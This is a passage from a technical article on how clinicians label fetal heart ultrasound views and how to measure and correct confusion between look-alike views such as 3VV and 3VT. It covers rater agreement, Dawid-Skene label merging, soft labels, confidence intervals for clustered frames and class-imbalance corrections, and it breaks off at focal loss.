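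A first-trimester study, *Color Doppler Patterns' Recognition Indicative of Congenital Heart Defects*, also found less agreement on abnormal hearts. Two operators judged the pattern of blood flow in the 4CV and the 3VT. They agreed perfectly on healthy fetuses, but in fetuses with heart defects, kappa for the 3VT was between 0.77 and 0.80.

Clinicians agree even less about image quality. In Azzam and colleagues' study, they gave the same score on a three-point scale to only 60.4% of the frames they had given the same view label. In the adult heart study *Automated echocardiography view classification and quality assessment with recognition of unknown views*, raters agreed on quality 44% of the time. A rule that requires a "clearly visible" trachea therefore makes the view label depend on a judgement that clinicians make inconsistently.

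### Settling disagreements

The simplest way to settle a disputed frame is adjudication, in which a third clinician decides or the original readers discuss it. The adjudicator should not know who gave which label, since they might otherwise defer to the more senior reader. Every dispute in the invented table above is between 3VV and 3VT, so the adjudicator's habits would in effect define the boundary between those two views. Adjudication also misses frames that both readers mislabeled in the same way, because only disputed frames are reviewed.

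With three or more readers, researchers can instead use the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each reader's confusion matrix together with the true labels. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019).

If the true labels were known, anyone could count each reader's errors. If the error rates were known, Bayes' rule would give the probable true labels. The method starts with neither and alternates between the two:

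1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true. Calculate each view's share of the frames, $\pi_k$, and each reader's confusion matrix, where $\theta_m(k,j)$ is the share of view $k$ frames that reader $m$ labels $j$.
3. Use these numbers to calculate the probability of each view for every frame.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting a frame with a 30% probability of being 3VT as 0.3 of a 3VT frame, until the numbers stop changing.

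The formula for step 3, for a frame that readers 1 to $M$ have labelled $z_1,\dots,z_M$, is

$$P(\text{view }k\mid z_1,\dots,z_M)\propto\pi_k\prod_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m(k,z_m)$$

Suppose three readers label 10,000 frames, of which 8,000 are 3VV and 2,000 are 3VT. Each reader mistakes 5% of the 3VV frames for 3VT. Reader A recognises 90% of the 3VT frames, but B and C are cautious and recognise only half. If their errors are independent, the labels are as follows.

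| Who says 3VT | Frames | Truly 3VT | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene probability of 3VT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 451 | 450 | 3VT | over 99% |
| A and one other | 938 | 900 | 3VT | 96% |
| B and C | 69 | 50 | 3VT | 72% |
| Only A | 811 | 450 | 3VV | 55% |
| Only B or only C | 822 | 100 | 3VV | 12% |
| Nobody | 6,909 | 50 | 3VV | under 1% |

The majority vote correctly labels 1,400 of the 2,000 3VT frames. B and C seem to recognise 68% of 3VT frames when judged against the vote, because their own misses helped decide it. After the first round, a frame that only A called 3VT therefore has a 16% probability of being 3VT. Over further rounds, the estimates for B and C fall to their true value of 50%, and the probability for that frame rises to 55%.

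Recall of the 3VT labels rises from 70% under the majority vote to 92.5%, while precision drops from 96% to 82%. In this example, majority voting misses many images of the rare view, much as an uncorrected classifier does.

The method assumes that readers' errors are independent of one another once the true view is fixed. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states this assumption and a second, that each reader behaves the same way throughout. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the method doesn't account for how difficult each item is.

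Shared errors can reverse the result. Suppose B and C miss the same 1,000 3VT frames because both label a frame 3VV whenever the trachea is in shadow. Each still recognises half of the 3VT frames. Starting from the majority vote, the method now estimates that B and C recognise every 3VT frame and that A mistakes about 14% of 3VV frames for 3VT. It assigns a near-zero probability of being 3VT to the 1,261 frames that only A labelled 3VT, although 900 of them are 3VT.

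Clinicians are prone to shared errors on look-alike views, since a shadow that misleads one will probably mislead the next. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD that accounts for how hard each item is. It sets the probability that reader $m$ labels item $i$ correctly at $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_m\beta_i})$, where $\alpha_m$ is the reader's ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the item is. Under GLAD, each reader is right half the time on a very hard frame, but their errors are still unrelated, so it doesn't describe two readers who tend to make the same mistake either. A better safeguard is to determine the correct labels for a sample of frames from other evidence, such as the full sweep, and compare the readers' real error rates with the estimated ones.

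### Is agreement a ceiling for the model?

In *Biologically Inspired Deep Learning Approaches for Fetal Ultrasound Image Classification*, Prochii, Dakhova and colleagues (2025) had three clinicians label 5,298 second-trimester images in 16 classes and merged the labels with the Dawid-Skene method. The hardest class was the point where the umbilical cord enters the abdomen, with 149 images. Their best model had a recall of 55% on it, and in a separate experiment two experts agreed about 54% of the time. They conclude that the model has reached the practical limit set by expert consensus.

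The two percentages measure different things. The 55% is how often the model chose the consensus label out of 16, while the 54% is how far two experts agreed on which images showed the cord's entry point at all. The arithmetic behind the 54% is also doubtful, because the experts marked 880 and 455 images, yet the reported overlap is 492, more than the second expert's total.

The recall figure is uncertain too. Across the ten best models, recall on this class ranged from 18% to 55%, and all the values are consistent with 33 test images of this class. If there were 33, a recall of 55% means the model correctly identified 18 of them, and its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 38% to 70%. The team also chose its final model partly for its result on this class.

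A model's measured accuracy can exceed the rate at which two readers agree. Suppose two readers choose between two views, and each is right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. They would agree on 82% of frames, but a perfect model would score 90% against either of them. A model can also become more accurate than the people who labelled its training data, because random errors partly cancel out over many similar frames. Errors that the readers share do not cancel, and the test would count the model as correct for repeating them.

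Low agreement can also come from the labelling scheme. Prochii and colleagues explain that the cord's entry point often appears in images whose main subject is something else, but their scheme allows only one label per image. Allowing two might resolve much of that disagreement without changing the images or the model. Their classes include the 4CV (78% recall) and a single three-vessel section (86%), so they don't test 3VV against 3VT.

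Missing structures set a firmer limit, but agreement reveals it only if the clinicians labelled single frames without the rest of the sweep.

### When clinicians cannot separate a pair

Merging two look-alike classes is the easiest choice. In *QuantumBoostNet*, Udrescu-Milosav and Udrescu (2026) merged 17 adult heart views into 14 because doctors could not reliably tell some of them apart on single frames. Their best model then reached an average accuracy of 77%, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 15% for the worst class. They give no results for the original 17 classes, so the effect of merging is unknown.

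If a screening tool merged 3VV and 3VT, its completeness check could no longer warn the operator that the 3VT was missing. A detector for arch defects would also receive frames that don't show the arches. Merging 4CV and LVOT would be worse, since a heart with transposition can look normal in the 4CV. A team that merges classes should keep the original labels so that it can undo the merge.

Soft labels keep the classes separate and record how clinicians' votes split. If two of three clinicians call a frame 3VV and the third calls it 3VT, its label is two-thirds 3VV and one-third 3VT. The training loss becomes $-\sum_k t_k\ln p_k$, where $t_k$ is the share of votes for view $k$ and $p_k$ is the model's probability for that view. This loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the shares. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that, where people systematically disagree, these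 shares are a better training target than any one person's vote.

Soft labels are hard to estimate from only a few clinicians. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) cites an experiment on everyday photographs in which soft labels made classifiers more robust and their confidence scores more accurate, but it used about 51 annotators per image. Fetal heart projects often have two or three. If clinicians as a whole were evenly split between two views for a frame, three chosen at random would still all agree one time in four.

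Asking each reader for more than one label may help. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), three to ten people per image answered yes, no or unsure for each possible digit, and the researchers turned the answers into probabilities. A cardiologist could rate 3VV and 3VT in the same way.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) warns that replacing the split with a majority vote overstates the probability of the majority class when readers truly disagree. But a screening programme that uses soft labels still has to decide how much support for 3VT is enough to record the view as obtained. By default, a frame with one-third support for 3VT counts as 3VV.

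An "uncertain" class lets clinicians decline to choose a view. Azzam and colleagues offered one, but none of the cardiologists or medical students in their study used it. Clinicians would probably need a rule for when to use it, such as whenever neither the trachea nor the meeting point of the arches is visible. In screening, every uncertain frame takes extra time, because the operator has to scan again or a clinician has to look at it. If researchers leave these frames out of the test set, the reported accuracy will overstate the accuracy of a classifier that has to label them in practice.

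Relabelling from video can help clinicians decide on many ambiguous frames, since the trachea may be obvious half a second later. In *EV9V*, several physicians labelled adult heart clips with a video annotation tool, without seeing each other's labels. However, labelling from video can give a frame a label that nothing in the frame supports. A single-frame classifier may then learn to guess from the operator's habits, whereas one that takes clips could use evidence from the surrounding frames.

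Labelling video is also slow. In the study by Azzam and colleagues, medical students took a median of 102.5 minutes to label one scan with the new software and 174.5 minutes with a spreadsheet. Their labels matched the experts' on only about 59% of frames with either method, and they did worst on the outflow tract and vessel views, so hiring cheaper annotators does not easily solve the problem.

For 3VV and 3VT, it is probably best to store one label from the single frame and another from the sweep. If the view is clear in the sweep but not in the frame, the frame lacks the necessary information, and better labelling of single frames can't fix that. If clinicians disagree even after seeing the sweep, the labelling rule needs work. This approach requires a second round of labelling, which a team could limit to these two views.

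### Clinicians' judgements inside training

Clinicians can also mark the image areas a model should use. The *MEDebiaser* system (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) displays a heat map of the areas that influenced each prediction. A physician outlines the correct area, and further training penalises the model both for wrong labels and for differences between the heat map and the outline.

This method was tested on about a tenth of a public chest X-ray collection, with 100 outlined images chosen for a rare finding, thickening of the lining of the lung. Recall for that finding was 0.306 before the extra training, 0.320 after training on the same images without the outlines, and 0.375 with them. With 50 outlined images, recall was 0.312. Precision with 100 outlined images was 0.160, so about five in six positive results were still wrong.

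In a separate user study, six physicians and six engineers tried the system on ear endoscopy images and mostly rated it well. Shi and colleagues focused on findings that often occur together in one image, and they report no error rate for any look-alike pair.

For 3VT, a clinician could outline the trachea. This might stop a classifier from relying on zoom or other signs of who did the scan, and might help it learn more from a few rare examples. It would not help with frames in which the trachea is hidden.

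More guidance of this kind is not always better. In *On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues trained chest X-ray models to match regions experts had marked, and varied the share of training data with these marks from none to all. They measured the models' performance on images from other sources and how much performance differed by sex and age group.

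Expert guidance improved performance on the outside images. The gaps between groups narrowed as the share of data with guidance rose to 75%, then widened at 100%. The study's tabulated results show a smaller gap in 18 of 24 comparisons, although the text reports 27 of 30. Random regions also narrowed the gaps but made the models less accurate, so a narrower gap does not prove that a model has learned from the experts. The study covers lung nodules and masses, fluid around the lungs, and fluid in the lungs, but did not test look-alike pairs.

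*Epistemic-aware Vision-Language Foundation Model for Fetal Ultrasound Interpretation* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of expert knowledge, a list of which views reveal each disease. Its system, FetalMind, writes reports and diagnoses from a whole set of fetal images. The training program swaps the images of the listed views between two fetuses' scans and teaches the model to prefer the diagnosis that came with the new images. For example, if a heart defect shows in the 3VT, moving that image to another fetus's scan should move the diagnosis too.

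Removing this part of the training lowered the F1 score for diagnosis from 31.1 to 26.7. The test removed the experts' links and the swapping together, so the links' separate effect is unknown. He and colleagues give results for diagnosis and report quality, but not for how often the system confuses particular views. Such confusion would matter because a 3VV mislabelled as a 3VT would lead the program to swap the wrong image.

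None of these three teams asked clinicians to compare two images directly, and no published fetal heart study seems to have done so. Clinicians could look at two frames at a time, without naming either, and say whether they show the same view or rate how alike they are. Clinicians who put the boundary between 3VV and 3VT in different places might still give similar answers. These comparisons would separate disagreement about the names of the views from disagreement about what the frames show.

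## Measuring how often two views are confused

The pair confusion rate is the share of images of one view that a classifier labels as the other view in a look-alike pair. A test should report the rate in both directions because the two can differ widely. In the first table of invented numbers above, the rate is 38% from 3VT to 3VV but only 3.3% from 3VV to 3VT.

### Building the test set

Researchers should put all the images of any one fetus in the same set, either training or test. Frames from one clip are so alike that a network trained on some of them can classify the others correctly by recognising the clip instead of the view. *SonoNet* (Baumgartner, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2016) describes an early classifier for 13 standard fetal views. It divides 2,694 examinations by case, using 80% for training and 20% for testing.

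Splitting by scan may not be enough, because some women have more than one. In a November 2025 study, *Automated and accurate view classification of fetal echocardiography using convolutional neural networks*, Shi, Bai and colleagues used 1,023 scans of 953 women. They split the images by case, but apparently did so separately for each of their eight views, since every view has almost exactly 60% of its patients in training, 20% in validation and 20% in the test set. A single split of all the women would rarely come out so even. If they did split view by view, one fetus could have its 3VT frames in the training set and its 3VV frames in the test set. That might even lower the measured accuracy, because a network that recognised the fetus would be biased towards the wrong label.

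The test set also needs the same mix of views as in practice. *Domain-guided data augmentation for deep learning on medical imaging* (Athalye and Arnaout, 2023) gives the class counts for the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) images that Arnaout and colleagues used. The specialist scans and the screening scans in the table come from the same 88 fetuses with normal hearts.

| View | Training images | Test images, specialist heart scans | Test images, screening scans |
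|---|---|---|---|
| 3VT | 3,193 | 306 | 678 |
| 3VV | 6,178 | 890 | 2,431 |
| LVOT | 6,735 | 1,800 | 3,755 |
| 4CV | 6,029 | 3,521 | 16,852 |
| Abdomen | 5,206 | 563 | 3,473 |
| Non-target | 25,082 | 4,365 | 193,801 |
| Total | 52,423 | 11,445 | 220,990 |

The 3VT makes up 6.1% of the training images but only 0.3% of the screening images. The ratio of 3VV frames to look-alike 3VT frames also rises, from 1.9 in training to 3.6 in screening. A classifier that learned the training ratio would therefore label slightly too many screening frames as 3VT.

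A test set with the natural mix may contain too few fetuses with a usable 3VT, so researchers need a second set enriched for that view. The extra images should come from new fetuses, ideally consecutive patients, because more frames of the same fetuses add little and hand-picked clear examples would make the task too easy. Recall and the pair confusion rates can be measured on the enriched set, since each is a share of the images of one true view, but precision has to be measured on the natural mix.

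Athalye and Arnaout balanced their screening set by cutting it down to 678 frames of each heart or abdominal view and 3,390 non-target frames. Balancing the set this way makes classifiers easier to compare but adds no three-vessel trachea (3VT) cases.

Ideally, the test patients would also come from a hospital that had no part in building the model. This is still rare, as only one of the 15 studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence-enabled prenatal ultrasound for the detection of fetal cardiac abnormalities* evaluated an existing model externally.

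### How the mix of views changes precision

Suppose a share $\pi$ of all images are 3VT, the classifier's recall for 3VT is $R$, and it wrongly labels a share $F$ of all other images as 3VT. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

The specificity is $1-F$, the share of other images that the classifier keeps out of the class. Even with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99%, a classifier would have a precision of only about 22% on the 220,990 screening images, because it would label 610 of the 678 3VT frames correctly and about 2,200 other frames wrongly as 3VT. With the mix of views in the training set, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of 85%.

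Precision on a balanced test set can therefore be misleading. Athalye and Arnaout retrained the UCSF classifier with conventional methods, as a baseline for a new way of varying the training images. On the balanced screening set, the retrained classifier had 46% recall and 65% precision for 3VT, or about 312 correct 3VT labels and 168 wrong ones.

That 65% precision would be lower on the full screening set, by an amount that depends on the true classes of the 168 mislabeled frames. If all of them were 3VV frames, precision would fall to 34%, because the full set has 3.6 times as many 3VV frames as the balanced one. If all were non-target frames, of which the full set has 57 times as many, precision would fall to 3%. Given a confusion matrix in counts, readers can calculate the precision themselves by scaling each row to the number of frames of that class in the full set.

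Measured precision can also be too low if the labels are incomplete. Baumgartner and colleagues used random video frames as their background class, and some of those frames showed a standard view that nobody had labelled. Measured precision for the fetal profile was only 46%, but a very large fraction of the apparent errors were correct detections. They tried to avoid this problem by sampling only frames in which the probe was moving, but this probably also removed some of the hardest background frames, in which the operator held the probe still near a standard view.

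The UCSF screening test had a similar difficulty, because the clinicians had labelled only views of diagnostic quality. Arnaout and colleagues report a specificity of 78% for separating these views from everything else. They reviewed the false positives that the classifier had accepted with a probability of at least 0.9 and found that two-thirds showed one of the target views, though at lower quality. Clinicians should therefore review a sample of the false positives before quoting a precision.

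### How averages hide a confused pair

On the UCSF screening images, a program that called every frame non-target would have an overall accuracy of 87.7%.

Some papers report a more flattering accuracy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and averages the results. A 3VT frame labelled 3VV then counts as an error for those two classes and as correct for all the others. If the classifier labels a share $a$ of the frames correctly and there are $K$ classes, this average is

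$$1-\frac{2(1-a)}{K}$$

Athalye and Arnaout report that the original UCSF model had an accuracy of 97.8% and an F-score of 93.4% on specialist scans, and an accuracy of 93.09% and an F-score of 79.27% on the balanced screening set. An F-score pooled over all classes equals the share of frames with the right label. Putting these F-scores into the formula with six classes gives exactly the two reported accuracies. The model therefore appears to have mislabeled about one in five frames in the balanced screening set, despite its reported accuracy of 93%.

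The area under the curve (AUC) can hide even more of the confusion between two views. For 3VT, it is the chance that the classifier gives a random 3VT frame a higher 3VT score than a random non-3VT frame. Only 1.1% of the non-3VT frames in the full screening set are 3VV, so a classifier that ranked 3VT against 3VV at random but got every other comparison right would still have an AUC of 0.994.

Averaging recall over the views is better because it gives the rare view as much weight as the common one. The average can still hide poor recall on one view. If five views have 98% recall and the 3VT has 40%, the average is 88%. A paper should give the recall of each view and the full confusion matrix, from which readers can calculate both pair confusion rates.

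### Intervals when one fetus gives many frames

Arnaout and colleagues report a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval that rounds to 90% at both ends. This interval is far too narrow, because the tens of thousands of target frames in the test came from at most 125 fetuses, and a classifier tends to get frames of the same fetus right or wrong together. For example, if a fetus lies with its spine towards the probe, the spine may cast a shadow over the trachea in every frame.

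A standard correction divides the number of frames by the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)c$$

where $m$ is the number of frames per fetus and $c$ measures how closely errors within a fetus go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all the same). Take the 38 of 100 3VT frames labelled 3VV in the invented table. If they came from 100 fetuses, the 95% interval for the pair confusion rate would be 29% to 48%. If they came from 10 fetuses with 10 frames each and $c$ were 0.5, the design effect would be 5.5, so the 100 frames would carry as much information as 18 independent ones. The interval would widen to roughly 20% to 60%.

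Researchers rarely know $c$, but they can resample the fetuses instead:

1. Draw fetuses at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set. Keep all the frames of each one.
2. Calculate the pair confusion rate on this new set.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

This method, called a cluster bootstrap, becomes unreliable with only about 10 fetuses. With so few, reporting the number of fetuses for which the classifier made an error is more honest.

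Results per fetus are also closer to what a completeness check does. The UCSF screening scans had about 28 3VV frames per fetus. If a classifier labelled 3.3% of them as 3VT and its errors were independent, 61% of scans would contain at least one 3VV frame labelled 3VT. A program that counted the 3VT as present after finding one such frame would then fail to flag most of the scans in which the operator had recorded a 3VV but no 3VT. Errors that cluster within a fetus would affect fewer scans, but the frame-level rate does not show how many. The test should therefore also count errors in the decision the program makes, such as whether a scan contains a 3VT.

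### How many fetuses are enough

To show with 95% confidence that a confusion rate is below 5%, a team needs 59 independent cases with no errors. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of no errors in 59 cases would be $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.8%. With 58 cases it would be just above 5%. Each case is one fetus, judged once, for example on whether the classifier labels the fetus's best 3VT frame as 3VV.

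The team needs more cases if it allows for errors. The last column of the table gives the chance that a classifier with a true confusion rate of 2% would pass.

| Errors allowed | Fetuses needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

A test therefore needs at least 59 fetuses before it could give a convincing result, but a good classifier would usually fail a test that small. The team also has to choose a row before it starts. If it added fetuses after each failure until the classifier passed, the 95% would no longer hold.

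Each of these fetuses needs a usable image of the rare view, so a team would have to scan more fetuses than it can use. At UCSF, 30% of scans had all five target views. If the same share had a usable 3VT, the team would need about 200 scans to find 59 such fetuses and about 600 to find 181.

A lower limit is much more demanding. Showing that a confusion rate is below 1% takes 299 fetuses with no errors.

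### A full example from adult hearts

*EV9V*, the 2026 study of nine adult heart views, reports its errors in unusual detail. Its 5,138 videos come from 703 patients, split into 504 for training, 72 for validation and 127 for testing. The classifier gives each video one label, so a clip's many frames do not inflate the sample size.

It labelled 94.0% of the 888 test videos correctly. The average over three training runs hides several much larger errors, and the five largest all fall within three look-alike pairs:

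| True view | Labelled as | Confusion rate | Rate in the other direction | Training videos of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasternal short axis | Short axis at the papillary muscles | 20% | 11% | 212 and 183 |
| Short axis at the apex | Pulmonary artery long axis | 16% | 9% | 317 and 319 |
| Five-chamber | Four-chamber | 12% | 2% | 217 and 858 |

In each of the first two pairs, the two views have almost the same number of training videos, so imbalance within the pair cannot explain the confusion. The difference between the two directions of confusion may be due to chance, since 20% and 11% in the first pair correspond to only about eight and six test videos.

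The five-chamber view is the more familiar case, in which a rare view has a common look-alike. The four-chamber view has four times as many training videos. The classifier labels 12% of five-chamber videos as four-chamber and 2% of four-chamber videos as five-chamber. Each rate corresponds to about five videos, because the test set has 40 five-chamber and 231 four-chamber videos. The same number of errors therefore lowers recall much more for the rare view.

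Even here, the imbalance may not be the main cause. To even out the classes, the researchers showed the network rare views more often during training. A hidden aorta could produce the same asymmetry, because a four-chamber view seldom seems to show an aorta that isn't there.

Madani, Arnaout and colleagues (2017), in *Fast and accurate classification of echocardiograms using deep learning*, had already seen such one-sided errors in adult heart recordings. Their classifier mistook pulsed-wave Doppler traces, which show blood speed at one point, for continuous-wave traces, which show it along a whole line, but almost never the reverse. They thought this made clinical sense because a slow pulsed-wave signal can look like a faint continuous-wave one. One-sided confusion is therefore a reason to check the class counts, but it doesn't prove that class imbalance caused the errors.

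*EV9V* sorts the errors into three types, all of which have counterparts in the fetal heart:

- Neighbouring planes can share most of their structures. The short-axis pairs above are examples, and so are the fetal RVOT and 3VV.
- One view can contain everything in another view plus a small extra structure, as the five-chamber view does. The fetal LVOT and 3VT are related to the 4CV and 3VV in the same way.
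- Some frames show the probe on its way between two views, as many do in the fetal sweep.

The researchers conclude that a view's anatomy matters more than its frequency, based partly on a rank correlation of 0.48 between frequency and F1 score (p about 0.19). With only nine views, this is weak evidence either way. An approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.3 to almost 0.9, which allows for no relationship or a very strong one.

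The correlation also depends heavily on one view. The four-chamber view taken from below the ribs has the fewest test videos, 35, but the third-highest F1 score, 96.7%. Leaving it out raises the correlation from 0.48 to 0.76. Because this exclusion was made after seeing the results, the higher figure proves nothing by itself, but the size of the change shows that the 0.48 is weak evidence too. The view was hardly ever confused with another, which supports the earlier argument that a rare view is mainly at risk if it has a common look-alike.

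The three pairs are better evidence for the claim about anatomy. Two of them have nearly equal class sizes in the training data, yet they account for four of the five largest errors. So similarity is enough to cause confusion, but we cannot tell from the study how much imbalance adds.

Small numbers of test videos limit all these comparisons. For the five views with fewer than 60 videos, the 95% intervals for recall are 14 to 24 percentage points wide, compared with 1.4 and 4.5 points for the two largest views. Some videos come from the same patient, but the intervals are calculated as if all videos were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

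The confusion rates may also be higher in everyday use. All the recordings came from one hospital, and the researchers excluded examinations with blurred or incomplete images. Every test video showed one of the nine views, so the classifier never had to reject a video that showed none of them.

### What fetal classifiers confuse

The table compares recall for each view in two fetal projects, with precision in brackets. The UCSF figures are for the classifier that Athalye and Arnaout retrained with conventional methods, and the screening column uses their balanced set.

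| View | SonoNet | UCSF, specialist scans | UCSF, screening scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 90% (93%) | 84% (75%) | 80% (66%) |
| 4CV | 73% (81%) | 86% (95%) | 79% (58%) |
| LVOT | 74% (82%) | 77% (80%) | 66% (60%) |
| RVOT | 58% (60%) | No class | No class |
| 3VV | 59% (68%) | 72% (91%) | 69% (72%) |
| 3VT | No class | 69% (62%) | 46% (65%) |

#### SonoNet

SonoNet did worst on the RVOT and the 3VV among the heart views, and Baumgartner and colleagues report that it often confused the two.

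Recall and precision give an upper limit on how often SonoNet confused the 3VV and RVOT views. The test set had 287 3VV frames and 284 RVOT frames. SonoNet wrongly labelled about 110 frames from all views as RVOT, so it can have mislabelled at most about 38% of the 3VV frames as RVOT. It wrongly labelled about 80 frames as 3VV, so it can have mislabelled at most about 28% of the RVOT frames as 3VV.

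Imbalance between the two views is an unlikely cause, because they were about equally common in the test and each training batch contained two images of every standard view. The result looks like the bell-curve example with a close pair of equal size, where both views lose recall.

SonoNet did better when it only had to find the best frame of each view in a whole video, which is easier because one clear frame is enough. Two experts checked its choices in 110 recordings and accepted 95% for the 4CV, 82% for the 3VV, 79% for the LVOT and 73% for the RVOT.

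SonoNet had no 3VT class, so its results reveal nothing about 3VV against 3VT.

#### The UCSF models

Arnaout and colleagues found in 2021 that their classifier's greatest confusion on screening scans was between 3VT and 3VV.

In the retrained version, 3VT recall was 69% on specialist scans and 46% on screening scans of the same fetuses. The hearts were the same, so the drop must come from how the operators recorded them or from the training set, which consisted mostly of specialist images. Recall for 3VV fell much less, from 72% to 69%.

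Confusion with 3VV explains at most half of the missed 3VT frames on the screening scans. The classifier missed about 366 of the 678 3VT frames but wrongly labelled only about 182 frames of any kind as 3VV, so at least 184 of the missed frames must have received another label. This means that no more than about 27% of 3VT frames were labelled as 3VV. The same calculation gives a limit of about 25% for 3VV frames labelled as 3VT.

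Many of the other missed frames may have gone to the non-target class. The clinicians had to judge whether each frame was good enough for diagnosis, and they agreed only moderately for both 3VT and 3VV. Only separating 3VT from 3VV better would not fix these errors. Recall for 3VT would stay below about 73% even if the classifier never labelled another 3VT frame as 3VV.

#### The 2025 study of eight views

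Shi and colleagues report much better results with a newer network, ConvNeXt. It labelled 97.8% of 2,071 test images correctly, and in 37 of the 46 errors the correct view ranked second. Recall was lowest, at 94.4%, for a short-axis view of the great vessels, and was above 98% for the 4CV, the LVOT and the long-axis views of the aortic and ductal arches.

The task was easier than SonoNet's or the UCSF screening test. Sonographers picked the images by hand from specialist recordings, so the test had no non-target frames and probably few frames that fell between two views. The study also excluded fetuses with severe heart defects. The fetuses were 26 weeks old on average, so their hearts were larger than at a routine screening scan.

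The 3VV and the 3VT were almost equally common, with 763 and 812 training images, and the researchers do not name them as a difficult pair. They plotted the network's features in two dimensions to see which views had similar features. The 3VT lay close to the RVOT, and the aortic arch lay close to the ductal arch. In both pairs, one view was clearly rarer in training, with 362 RVOT images against 812 3VT images, and 320 ductal arch images against 1,399 aortic arch images.

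This pattern could reflect class imbalance, but closeness on such a map does not measure how often two views are confused. Recall for both the 3VT and the RVOT was above 95%. Views with more training images also tended to be classified more accurately, but the ductal arch had the fewest images and its accuracy still exceeded 98%.

The ductal arch result comes from 52 test images of only 10 fetuses. A recall above 98% means that at most one image was misclassified. If each fetus counts as one case, the upper 95% confidence limit for the error rate is 26% if no fetus had an error and 39% if one did.

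## Correcting for unequal class sizes in training

Most corrections for class imbalance either give images from rare classes more weight during training or shift the class scores. For a look-alike pair, both methods mainly move the threshold between the two views, which raises recall for the rare view and lowers it for the common one.

### Moving along a fixed trade-off

The earlier example has one feature, a distance of $d=2$ between the views, and ten 3VV frames for every 3VT frame. Subtracting ln(10), or about 2.3, from the 3VV score cancels the imbalance and returns recall to 84% for both views, but overall accuracy falls from about 93% to 84%. The table shows smaller and larger corrections for 1,000 3VV frames and 100 3VT frames.

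| Subtracted from the 3VV score | 3VT recall | 3VV recall | 3VV frames labelled 3VT | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 98% | 16 | 93% |
| 1.15 | 66% | 94% | 58 | 92% |
| 2.30 | 84% | 84% | 159 | 84% |
| 3.45 | 94% | 66% | 336 | 69% |

In every row, the two recalls satisfy

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{recall}_{\text{rare}})+\Phi^{-1}(\text{recall}_{\text{common}})=d$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses the bell-curve formula used earlier. With $d$ fixed at 2, one recall can rise only if the other falls. The AUC for the pair is 0.92 in every row, so the correction does not separate the views any better. If better features raised $d$ to 3, the halfway threshold would give both views a recall of 93%.

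The full correction also increases the number of images of the common look-alike misclassified as 3VT from 16 to 159, which lowers precision for 3VT from 74% to 35%.

### Resampling and class weights

Resampling changes how often images of each class appear in training. One family of schemes draws class $c$, which has $n_c$ training images, with probability

$$\frac{n_c^{a}}{\sum_k n_k^{a}}$$

Setting $a=1$ keeps the natural mix, and $a=0$ makes all classes equally frequent. The compromise $a=1/2$ turns a ratio of 10 to 1 into about 3 to 1. A team can even out the mix by repeating images from rare classes (oversampling) or leaving out images from common ones (undersampling). *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026) warns that resampling can overfit the rare class or lose information about the common one.

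A class-weighted loss keeps every image and multiplies its loss by a weight, giving $-w_y\ln p_y$ for an image of class $y$. The usual weight is $w_c=N/(Kn_c)$, where $N$ is the number of images and $K$ the number of classes. For a group of indistinguishable frames of which a share $q$ are 3VT, the weighted loss is lowest at

$$p=\frac{w_{\text{3VT}}\,q}{w_{\text{3VT}}\,q+w_{\text{3VV}}(1-q)}$$

Weighting the loss by class adds $\ln(w_{\text{3VT}}/w_{\text{3VV}})$ to the log-odds of 3VT over 3VV. With weights of 10 to 1, this adds ln(10), the same shift as in the table. In theory, showing each 3VT frame ten times or dropping nine in ten 3VV frames has the same effect. In practice, the weights may do less than the formula predicts, because a network that already fits every training frame almost perfectly has little loss left to reweight.

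SMOTE, which Chawla and colleagues proposed in 2002, creates artificial examples of a rare class by interpolating between real ones. *CLIMD* (Han, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other corrections on molecular data from breast cancers. The plain model and undersampling both reached 83.6% accuracy, class weights reached 84.8%, and SMOTE reached 79.7%. The gain from class weights was within the spread of the results. Interpolating between two ultrasound frames could blur the trachea or show it twice, so SMOTE on raw images seems a poor choice for the 3VT too.

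Cui and colleagues argued in 2019 that counting images overstates how much a large class contributes, because its images overlap in content. Their class-balanced loss replaces the count $n$ with an effective number,

$$E_n=\frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}$$

and weights each class by $1/E_n$. With $\beta=0.999$, 1,000 frames count as 632 and 100 frames as 95, so the rare class gets 6.6 times the weight instead of 10. The formula depends only on $n$. It cannot tell 100 frames of one fetus from single frames of 100 fetuses.

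The choice of loss weights affects accuracy, but the gains are limited. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) compares several weighting schemes on small photographs in 100 classes. Its own method was the most accurate, scoring 6 to 7 percentage points higher than ordinary cross-entropy.

### Focal loss

Focal loss gives more weight to images that the network finds hard:

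$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$$

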